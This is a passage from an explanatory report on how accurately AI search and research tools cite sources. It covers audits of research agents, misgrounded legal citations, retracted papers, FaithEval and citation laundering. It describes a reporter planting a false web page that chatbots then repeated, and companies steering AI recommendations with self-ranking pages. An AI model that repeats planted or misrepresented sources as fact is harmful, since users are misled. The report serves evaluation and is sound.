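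Of the model's 658 claims, 401 had an exact quotation that didn't fully support them. In 347 of these, the claim added a detail that wasn't in the quotation, such as the starting date for the aspirin. Another 40 overstated a recommendation's strength, nine applied a finding to too wide a group, and five presented an association as a cause.

The AI judge then searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence (last column of the table) and found support for 316 of the 347 claims with extra details. So most of Opus's low score came from quoting too little of the guidelines rather than misrepresenting them. The 54 claims that overstated strength, scope or cause make up 8.4% of Opus's claims with exact quotations, against 4.6% for GPT-5.4, a far smaller gap than the one between 37.1% and 75.6%.

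Which number matters depends on the use. A doctor with no time to open the guideline needs quotations that cover the whole claim, while someone worried about distorted evidence should look at the overstatements. Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the models explicitly to quote support for every point, which helped most of them somewhat but didn't close the gap. The researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the evidence needed to answer them. Scores could be lower on real questions.

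### A procedure for checking one citation

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows why a checker should read beyond the matching passage. Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, stated that a new Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*, a real case that does describe that law.

1. **Open the source.** This means the court's full opinion, since a summary or search result may leave out the part that matters. For a scientific claim, it means the full paper rather than its abstract.
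2. **Read around the passage.** The checker needs to know whose view it gives and what kind of document it is in. In *Byrd*, the description of the law comes from the court's account of the facts and its analysis.
3. **Restate what the author claims, and how strongly.** Here the restatement might be "Missouri passed this law, and its Supreme Court held it unconstitutional".
4. **Compare scope and certainty with the answer.** The checker compares the people, place and date, and whether the author describes something as possible, likely or certain. Lexis+ AI presented the law as being in force, whereas the opinion struck it down.
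5. **Look for contrary text in the same document.** Conclusions, limitations and footnotes are good places to search. In this case the court's decision contradicts the answer, even though an earlier passage seems to support it.

It helps to write the restatement before going back to the answer, because a checker who has the claim in mind can easily read it into the source. The procedure also works for an AI judge, as long as the judge receives the whole document and must quote the evidence for and against the claim.

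These steps can show that a citation represents its source fairly, but not that the source represents the wider evidence, so a checker also needs to search for studies that disagree, ideally starting with a systematic review. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a medical source should suit the reader's situation, and that its suitability depends on its date, its study design and the population it covers. For example, a trial in young men may support a sentence about young men but be the wrong evidence for a woman of 80.

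### Audits of research agents

A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on questions that required combining several sources. A program paired each sentence with the pages it cited, downloaded those pages, and checked whether the links worked. AI judges then checked whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

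For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations were relevant. The share of citations that passed the factual test ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, and 94% of its citations were relevant, but only 48% passed the factual test. Someone who clicks a few links and glances at the pages would get a much better impression of these reports than someone who reads them.

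But a failed factual test doesn't mean the claim is false. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it or lacked the fact, or if the judge was uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which can penalise a model for placing one link at the end of a paragraph. And it judged each page separately, so both citations can fail when a sentence combines facts from two pages.

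The number of questions is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues report 130, but their table includes success rates of 83.3% and 96.7%, which no whole number of successes out of 130 would produce. Both rates are possible with 30 questions, so some of the results may come from a smaller set.

They then varied how many searches and other tool calls two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the factual test fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share with working links and the share that were relevant both stayed above 92%.

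Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model given too many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the scoring method could also explain part of the fall. A model that reads more pages may write more sentences that combine them, and those sentences will score lower if they are checked against one page at a time. Scoring each sentence against all its cited pages together would help separate the two explanations.

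Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, audited public search engines and research agents in August 2025, using 303 questions. Of these, 168 came from a website that sets out both sides of public debates, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135. For each answer, an AI judge compared every statement with every listed source, whether or not the statement cited it. The results form two tables of ones and zeros. *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and *F*ᵢⱼ is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Then

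citation accuracy = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*F*ᵢⱼ / Σ *C*ᵢⱼ,

where the sums run over all pairs. This is a simple form of citation precision. Because the judge also examines sources that a statement doesn't cite, the audit can distinguish a misplaced citation from a statement that no listed source supports.

The audit also classed an answer to a debate question as one-sided if all its points favoured the same side.

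| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 62.9% | 0.0% |
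| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give the range of citation accuracy as 40–80%, although GPT-5's ordinary web search falls below it. The last column is the closest these audits come to measuring selective evidence. GPT-5 deep research cited its sources most accurately, yet more than half of its debate answers gave only one side. You.com's ARI agent never gave a one-sided answer, but most of its citations were inaccurate. Citation accuracy and balance of evidence therefore need separate scores.

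The individual figures may be inaccurate. On 100 statements that people also checked, the correlation between the AI judge's verdicts and theirs was only 0.62. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. An accurate citation requires a source that supports the statement, so a system with 58% citation accuracy should have a fair number of supported statements, but the table shows almost none. Both results could be right if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question, or the judge may have made mistakes.

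### Law, medicine and news

Specialists can spot misuse that a general AI judge might miss. Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial legal research tools in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and its links generally led to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every answer, even when the case was irrelevant.

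They call an answer misgrounded if it cites a source for a key proposition that the source doesn't support, or if the source doesn't apply. This is stricter than an ordinary support test, since a decision from the wrong jurisdiction fails even if it contains the proposition. Several of the errors they found involved real cases:

- Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.
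- The same tool cited the US Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. U.S.* for the opposite of what the Court had held.
- Lexis+ AI described the rule in an earlier case, *Arturo D.*, as good law, and cited the case that had overturned it.

More than one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI contained a false or misgrounded statement, as did a third of Westlaw's. These figures include answers that were simply wrong, and the researchers checked the grounding only of correct answers, so the figures can't be read as rates of misused citations. Westlaw's answers were also much longer than the others', which gave each one more chances to contain an error. The products have changed since 2024, but a checker can still use the examples as a list of things to look for.

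In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup, an automated system, to test seven models on 800 medical questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources to check. Its preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), counts a statement as supported if at least one source anywhere in the same answer supports it. The automatic judgements agreed with a consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

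Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of answers contained at least one such statement. This suggests that the errors cluster. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), but just over half of the actual answers were. An auditor who samples one statement per answer would miss this pattern, which means that some answers are much less reliable than the average suggests.

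In the EBU and BBC news study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster used the same 30 questions, translated where necessary, and asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. The journalists could rate an answer as having no, some or significant issues in each of several categories.

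They found significant sourcing issues in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These issues include answers with no sources as well as claims that the cited page doesn't support, so the misuse of real sources accounts for only part of the total. Important context was missing from 14% of answers, some of which also had sourcing issues.

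Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in them. Nieman Lab reports that in the BBC's earlier study, assistants altered or invented 13% of quotations from BBC articles. That is a share of quotations rather than answers, so the two figures don't show a trend.

Many of the errors in the study come from mismatched dates. Asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot stated that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. Other errors come from a single wrong word. ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience", when the cited article had suggested that he lacked preparation. Both answers would pass a check that the source is on the same topic, and they might pass a careless check that it supports the claim.

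In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The two rounds differed somewhat in their questions and assistant versions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### How often people misquote

People make these mistakes as well. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in medical publications. In this literature, a quotation is any claim with a reference, whether or not it copies the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way and 8.0% are seriously wrong.

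In a serious error, the source usually doesn't support the claim at all. For example, authors wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources they cited didn't mention the syndrome. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, where authors cite a review for a finding that came from another paper. An AI judge would probably pass many of these, because the review does contain the finding.

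Individual studies vary widely, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a total error rate from 5% to 46%. They found no improvement since the 1980s. Their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported a higher rate of 25.4%, but most of the difference comes from a change in the calculation. Authors often cite the same paper several times, so dividing the number of errors by the number of references exaggerates the error rate. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the older studies by estimating the number of quotations, they got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, also corrected for this and got 14.5%.

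The estimate could still be a little low, because Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 of the studies, and the error rate in the other 24 was 21.5%. Roughly 15–22% is therefore a reasonable human baseline for quotation errors in medical papers, with serious errors in about one quotation in 12.

The best results among the research agents come close to this. About 21% of citations from GPT-5 deep research were inaccurate, and 23% of those from Claude Opus 4.5 failed Onweller and colleagues' factual test. Most of the other systems did considerably worse. The comparison is rough because AI judges did the grading and failed some claims that a human checker would have passed. SourceCheckup was more lenient in one way, since it let any source in the answer count as support, but about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were still unsupported.

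The human rate is per quotation, so it would be unfair to compare it with the share of whole answers that contain an error. Suppose a person writes an answer with five quotations, each with an independent 8% chance of a serious error. The chance of at least one serious error is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. That is slightly higher than the 31% of news answers with significant sourcing issues, so the news figure alone doesn't show that assistants misuse sources more often than people do. To find out, an evaluator could ask people and models the same questions, remove anything that identifies the writer, and have the same raters check every citation.

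## Checking that the source is right and still current

An answer can represent its source fairly and still be false because the source is wrong, as with the Harbour Museum's old page. The source may be out of date, withdrawn by its publisher, honestly mistaken or written to deceive, and each of these needs its own check.

| Problem | Example | Main check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
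| Outdated | The Harbour Museum's old page gives last year's opening time | Compare the date of the fact with the date of the page, and look for a newer page | Undated pages, and changes that nobody has announced online |
| Withdrawn | A journal has retracted a study of the museum's effect on visitors' memory | Look the study up in retraction records | Unsound studies that no journal has retracted |
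| Mistaken | A travel guide misprints the opening time | Compare the guide with a primary source, here the museum itself | Errors in the primary source |
| Written to deceive | A rival attraction runs a fake review site that calls the museum unsafe | Find out who published the page and what they gain | Publishers who hide who they are |

### Outdated pages

A page can be much newer than the facts on it. An article from this week may quote a museum's visitor numbers for 2019, and a "last updated" date may reflect only a spelling correction. A checker should find the date of the fact itself and look for a later statement from the same organisation. The checker should also consider how quickly such facts change, since a ten-year-old page is good enough for the name of the museum's founder but not for its opening hours.

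*HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information in retrieval-augmented generation, compares models' answers when they are given current passages, outdated passages, both or neither. All the models did fairly well with only current passages. Adding outdated ones substantially reduced accuracy and increased harmful outputs, and having only outdated passages was riskier than having no relevant passage.

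A likely reason is that a model with no relevant passage may answer from its training or reply that it doesn't know, whereas an outdated passage gives it a specific wrong answer. Developers may therefore do better to remove a stale page immediately, even if they have no replacement.

### Retracted papers

A journal can retract, or withdraw, a published paper because of a serious problem. Retractions are public, so a program can look up each cited paper in the Retraction Watch database or in Crossref, a registry of academic publications. Models that rely on memory are much worse at identifying retracted papers than such a program would be.

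Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models had no web access, but the test was otherwise easy because the papers had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. They mostly recognised the same papers, so together they recognised only 36 of the 161, or 22%.

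The models often replied that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they were relying on the abstract rather than prior knowledge. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they often got the reason wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but the journal's notice cited problems with the account of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

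The models raised only 55 false alarms in about 49,000 usable verdicts on the full text of sound papers. Three papers in that collection turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models gave the right verdict on them in eight of nine cases. This is a very small sample, but it suggests an easy remedy, which is to look up each paper's status and include it in the text given to the model.

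Search tools could do this, but those available in 2025 often didn't. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether a journal had retracted it, and why.

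| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three are the ones sold specifically for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several such tools rely on their own databases, which their makers don't regularly update from public records.

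Requiring five correct answers is strict. A tool with an independent 88% chance of answering each question correctly would pass only 53% of the time, the same rate as ChatGPT 5. Counting unflagged papers is lenient, because a tool can't repeat a retracted paper it never finds.

The same problem affects *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which asked each of three models one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's count may be low because it failed to find the papers, not because it was cautious.

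Specialised tools also did badly in a test by *MIT Technology Review* in June 2025. beSpacific, a blog that quotes the results, reports that Elicit used 5 of the 21 retracted papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus has since added retraction data from several sources, and its co-founder admitted that the data had been poor "until recently".

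Asking a chatbot whether references have been retracted is not a reliable substitute for looking them up. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a study in which researchers asked 21 chatbots to pick out the retracted papers from a list of 132 publications. The chatbots made many mistakes and gave different results when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

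An AI judge that rates the quality of sources can miss retractions too. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers 30 times each. None of ChatGPT's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and it gave 190 of the papers fairly high scores.

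*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring systems on this directly:

*R*ₐ = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, citations that support a claim).

Mentioning a retracted paper as part of a subject's history does not lower an answer's score. If an answer has 20 supporting citations and one is to a retracted paper, it scores 0.95. Adding 20 sound citations raises the score to 0.975, even though the bad claim is still there. An evaluator can avoid rewarding this padding by also reporting how many answers rely on at least one retracted paper. Most answers on ordinary topics will score close to 1, and *Dead Science Walking* recommends the measure mainly for disputed or fraud-prone topics.

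A paper with no retraction on record may still be unsound, because journals can take years to retract a bad paper and never retract many others. The lookup can also miss a copy posted elsewhere under a different identifier, or a later article that repeats the retracted finding (a problem covered in the next section). A retracted paper may still contain true statements, but it no longer counts as evidence, so a claim that relied on it needs another source.

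### Honest mistakes

Nobody keeps a list of ordinary errors, so a checker has to compare the source with a primary one, meaning the document or data closest to the fact. If a travel guide says a museum opens at 10 and the museum's current notice says 11, the checker should use the notice's time. For a legal claim, the primary source is the court's opinion, and for a statistic, it is the original dataset. This comparison takes time, and the primary source may not be public. It may also be wrong, since museums can misprint their own hours and scientists can make faulty measurements.

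One test suggests that models can't reliably find a source's errors by reading it alone. Thelwall asked the same three models whether papers from eight journals contained clear errors of method. Depending on the journal, Gemma reported errors in 97–99% or more of the papers for which it gave a verdict, and GPT OSS in 58–95%. A manual check of 30 papers found that some of the alleged errors were not errors, some were trivial and two were plausible. Even if many of the complaints were fair, a model that flags nearly every paper doesn't help readers decide which ones to distrust.

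Asking whether a claim is true can produce the opposite bias. ChatGPT responded positively to statements about two-thirds of the time in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Sheffield test. At least one of those statements had been known to be false for more than a decade.

### Pages written to deceive

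In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested whether a false page could get into chatbots' answers. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill, based on a contest that never took place, and put himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. According to Futurism, chatbots' answers occasionally included a note that the page might be a joke, and Anthropic's Claude did not present the ranking as real.

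Germain also invented some traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary brought up his website and described two of them, including their home cities. That answer would pass the "according to" test, because the page makes those claims.

The experiment shows that the deception can work but not how often it does. Germain chose subjects that no honest page was likely to cover, so the systems had little to compare his claims with. He expects them to do much better on common knowledge, where many sources agree. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a rival page naming herself champion, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks his version won because other pages had repeated it, including the BBC article that exposed it as false. One failed attempt can't confirm that explanation,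 but if it is right, a correction can make the original falsehood look better established.

Companies can use the same weakness to promote their products. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, asked for the best product of some kind, relied about 44% of the time on a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. He also found reviews of a medical product that came from a fake study its maker had put online.

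A checker can ask who owns the page, whether they profit if readers believe it, and whether anyone without a stake reports the same thing. Real events usually leave other traces. A real contest, for example, would have an organiser, a venue and losing competitors. A checker who asks these questions will notice when a company praises itself on its own website, but may miss one that hides behind an independent-looking site or pays for an article on a reputable one.

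### Why a model picks one source over another

Models don't reliably check these things when they choose what to rely on or cite. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that models rely too much on how relevant a document is to the question. Many style changes based on research into what people find credible had no effect on the models or made a document less convincing to them. This may help explain the hot-dog result, since a page that answers exactly the question asked is highly relevant whoever wrote it. Other studies reviewed in *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), including *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), found that the type of source also sways models when documents conflict.

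Selvam and Ghosh's audit, CiteChoice, examines which of two pages a model cites when both support the same fact, a choice that should depend less on reliability. GPT-5.4 searched the web to answer 129 everyday questions, and the researchers saved everything it read. They found 113 pairs of pages from the same search that appeared to support the same fact, and a human reviewer later confirmed 103 of them. The researchers then changed one thing about a pair, left the rest of the saved search untouched, and had the model write the final answer again.

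One change was the order of the two pages. In the original searches, the model cited 85.1% of pages that appeared first in the results and 42.8% of those that appeared fifth, but this gap could reflect quality, because search engines put better pages first. Moving a page above the other raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and in a separate set of 56 pairs it made no difference on average.

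The other change was format. The researchers had an AI write two versions of one page in each pair. Both contained the same facts, but one was in continuous prose and the other had headings, short paragraphs, and lists or a table. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). The rival page lost almost none, and the total number of citations did not increase. The model may also have been more likely to cite the structured version at all, but the estimated gain of 4.5 points was too uncertain to tell (−1.4 to 10.4).

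The audit shows that a page can collect more citations without containing better evidence, so the number of citations is a poor guide to a source's quality. It can't establish that headings or lists caused the gain, because the wording of the two versions also differed slightly and a test that changed only the layout gave inconsistent results. It also doesn't show that tidy formatting would lead a model to prefer a false page to a true one, because the pages in each pair agreed with each other.

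A single answer is also unreliable evidence of how a system chooses its sources. When the researchers generated answers again from identical input, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. Anyone comparing systems on this should generate several answers to each question.

### FaithEval's three tasks

Some benchmarks give a model full marks for repeating false claims from a document it was given. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models stick to the documents they receive, using about 4,900 questions in three tasks.

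| Task | Documents | Answer that scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (2,400 questions) | They give figures for Dallas commuters in 2015, but the question is about 2009 | "Unknown" |
| Inconsistent (1,500) | One names the tiger in *Life of Pi* as Richard Parker and another as William Shakespeare | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual (1,000) | An invented passage gives evidence that wood is magnetic, and the question asks why a branch floats | "Wood is magnetic" |

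For the unanswerable task, the researchers had a language model remove the evidence from real passages. For the inconsistent task, it wrote a second version of a passage that supported a different answer. For the counterfactual task, it wrote passages supporting a wrong option in multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Every prompt tells the model being tested to use only the information provided. In the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, the prompt also explains when to reply "unknown" or "conflict".

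The 18 models, all from September 2024 or earlier, did worse when they had to say that an answer was missing. Their accuracy on these unanswerable questions was 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower than on the original versions. On inconsistent documents, OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged 89% accuracy and Microsoft's Phi-3 models only 6%. The instruction to report conflicts also lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary documents from 90% to 85%.

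These two tasks reward behaviour that most users would want. If a system retrieves both the museum's old page and its new notice, reporting the conflict is better than picking one at random. A model that checked the dates could do better.

The counterfactual task is harder to interpret because it gives the model false passages and awards a point for choosing the false answer. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no document, and scored 47.5% on the task when given the false passages. People scored 95% on a sample, and Ming and colleagues describe the difference as a "significant gap in faithfulness".

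Knowing more science may lower a model's score. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, ran the counterfactual task on four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model. Scores fell as the models grew, from 56.1% with 7 billion weights to 51.6% with 14 billion, 47.0% with 32 billion and 45.2% with 72 billion. Larger models generally retain more facts, and Si and colleagues suggest that this creates more conflicts with the documents. The larger models could therefore be resisting false claims more often, which the benchmark records as lower faithfulness.

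### When a model should follow a false document

A user often wants only what the document contains. A lawyer who asks about an unusual clause in a contract doesn't want the model to substitute the usual one, and a reader asking about a novel wants the events in it. The model's memory may also be wrong. If it learned the Harbour Museum's old hours in training, it has to follow the new notice over its memory to answer correctly.

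*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factual error, defining hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the training data or the input. In one example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the games took place "according to the doc". The reply "Paris" counts as a hallucination, even though the games were in Paris. In another, a model whose training data ends in 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date, but it isn't a hallucination because it matches the training data.

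The first verdict is fair because the question was about the document. "According to the passage, wood is magnetic" is likewise a true statement about a passage, even though wood is not magnetic. FaithEval's question is about why a branch floats, and a model needs to give only the exact answer, so the test can't distinguish a model that is reporting the passage from one that has accepted it. It also gives no credit for a warning that the passage is wrong (a later section covers models that object to altered passages).

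The score is easy to misread outside the original paper. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety-testing platform that groups FaithEval with TruthfulQA under "hallucination" and averages the results in each category. TruthfulQA rewards rejecting popular falsehoods, but about a fifth of FaithEval rewards affirming false science, so someone who sees only the average can't tell which of these a model is good at. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for legal work and other uses, includes only FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, which is a sensible choice for anyone who wants to reward caution without also rewarding credulity.

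A little arithmetic shows when following documents leads to the truth. Let *q* be the share of questions for which the system's document is false, *h* the share of true answers when the document is sound, and *r* the share of true answers when it is false. Then

P(true) = (1 − *q*)*h* + *qr*.

A model can't give both the true answer and the false one, so its score on a counterfactual test is at most 1 − *r* for the documents in that test. A perfect score means that *r* is 0.

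Suppose that one document in ten is false. Model A repeats whatever it reads, so *h* = 1, *r* = 0 and 90% of its answers are true. Model B sometimes departs from its documents. It gives the true answer for 98% of the true documents (*h* = 0.98) and half of the false ones (*r* = 0.5), so 93.2% of its answers are true (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5). If the counterfactual test uses similar falsehoods, A scores 100% and B at most 50%.

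Which model is better depends on the kind of error in the documents. If no model could recognise the errors, such as a wrong sales figure from a private company, *r* falls to 0 for B as well. Only 88.2% of B's answers are then true, so A is better. FaithEval's counterfactual passages, by contrast, contradict school science, so a model has good reason to disagree with them.

### Training a model to follow its documents

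Developers also train models on altered passages. *Context-DPO* (2024), by Bi, Huang and colleagues, uses pairs of answers to questions about such passages. It labels the answer that repeats the alteration "faithful" and the one that keeps to the real fact "stubborn", and trains the model to prefer the faithful one. Conversely, in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (2025), Bi, Liu and colleagues found that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to its documents.

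In May 2025, Si and colleagues published CANOE, a method that uses reinforcement learning. They started with about 30,000 simple facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write passages and questions about them, which produced 10,000 training examples. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require several steps of reasoning, and some mix information about different subjects. Counterfactual passages replace the right name with a similar but false one.

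For each question, the model writes a long answer followed by a short one. The reward is the sum of three points:

1. **Accuracy.** The short answer exactly matches the answer in the passage.
2. **Proxy.** When the long answer replaces the passage in the model's input, the model can still work out that same short answer.
3. **Format.** The output has the required layout.

Suppose a passage falsely states that Super Mario comes from France. A model that answers "France" in both places earns three points, while one that answers "Japan" earns only the format point. If the model explains in its long answer that the passage says France but the game really comes from Japan, it earns nothing extra, and it risks losing the proxy point if it then extracts "Japan" from that answer. Training on these passages therefore gives the model no reason to warn the reader.

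The method increased adherence, raising an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on FaithEval's counterfactual task from 52.0% to 74.6%. More importantly for users, the model also improved on ordinary questions with real retrieved passages, where the share of responses containing the correct answer rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. So learning to use documents can make answers more accurate when most of the documents are sound.

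The counterfactual passages contributed to the improvement. When Si and colleagues replaced them with factual ones, the average on short-answer tests fell from 73.1% to 67.8%. Some of that fall is to be expected, because the correct answer on several of those tests is counterfactual. The better evidence comes from summaries and other long answers based on ordinary documents, where the share with no unsupported statement fell from 74.6% to 69.7%.

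In early experiments, models rewarded only for short answers learned to copy phrases from the passage even when the task called for a full answer. An AI judge gave a quality score of 23.5 to the long answers from a model trained with short-answer rewards, compared with 79.7 for the full method.

Si and colleagues also report that CANOE maintains factuality, because the trained models did about as well as before training on FaithEval's science questions when given no passage. That test shows the models kept their knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they use it when a document is wrong. On the counterfactual task, the trained Llama model chose the false answer far more often than the original did.

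To find out how a trained model answers a user who wants the truth, an evaluator could present the same false passages without the instruction to use only the information provided. The evaluator would count true answers and warnings as successes. A second set of prompts could ask what the passage claims, and the evaluator would count the passage's false answer as correct. A model that does well on both sets can report a document's claims accurately without presenting them as true.

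## Tracing a claim to its origin

A checker can confirm that three pages are current and that each supports an answer, yet have only one piece of evidence, because two of the pages copied the third. In citation laundering, a weak, false or invented claim gains authority as people repeat it through sources that look independent or reputable. Nobody has to intend it. Each writer may cite the previous one accurately, so every citation can pass the "according to" test.

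### Five ways it happens

| Mechanism | Example | What a checker would find |
|---|---|---|
| Lost origin | A dozen travel sites give the Harbour Museum's attendance as 80,000 a year | None of them names a source |
| Hypothesis cited as a finding | A historian suggests that the museum's figurehead "may" come from a ship called the *Aurora*. A guidebook cites her and drops the "may" | The historian was only guessing |
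| Secondary source cited as primary | A journalist cites the guidebook for a laboratory's dating of the figurehead | The guidebook contains no laboratory results |
| Circular reporting | Someone adds an invented nickname for the museum to an online encyclopedia. A newspaper copies it, and the encyclopedia's editors then cite the newspaper | The nickname was in the encyclopedia first |
| Published invention | A chatbot invents a study of the museum. An author lists it in a paper, and a search tool later finds the listing | The study doesn't exist |

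### Greenberg's citation network

Claims were gaining unfounded authority through citation long before chatbots. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the belief that β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the claim, and recorded what each one stated and which papers it cited in support, which gave him a network of 675 citations. He then used a method similar to search engines' ranking of web pages to pick out the ten most authoritative papers.

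All ten supported the claim, but only four had experimental data on whether the protein was present in patients' muscles. Those four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. They found five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to original data, and the six critical papers received 6%.

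Greenberg named the distortions he found:

- **Citation bias:** ignoring papers that conflict with the claim.
- **Amplification:** citing papers that have no data on the claim, such as reviews. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of the chains of citations in the network.
- **Citation diversion:** changing what a paper means. One study found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation.
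- **Citation transmutation:** turning a hypothesis into a fact by citing it. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and another cited it for the statement that they come before other damage.
- **Dead-end citation:** citing a paper that doesn't contain the claim. Nine of the 37 citations about the timing of the deposits were of this kind.
- **Back-door invention:** repeatedly citing brief abstracts as if they were full, peer-reviewed papers.
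- **Title invention:** reporting an experimental result in a paper's title when the paper contains no such experiment.

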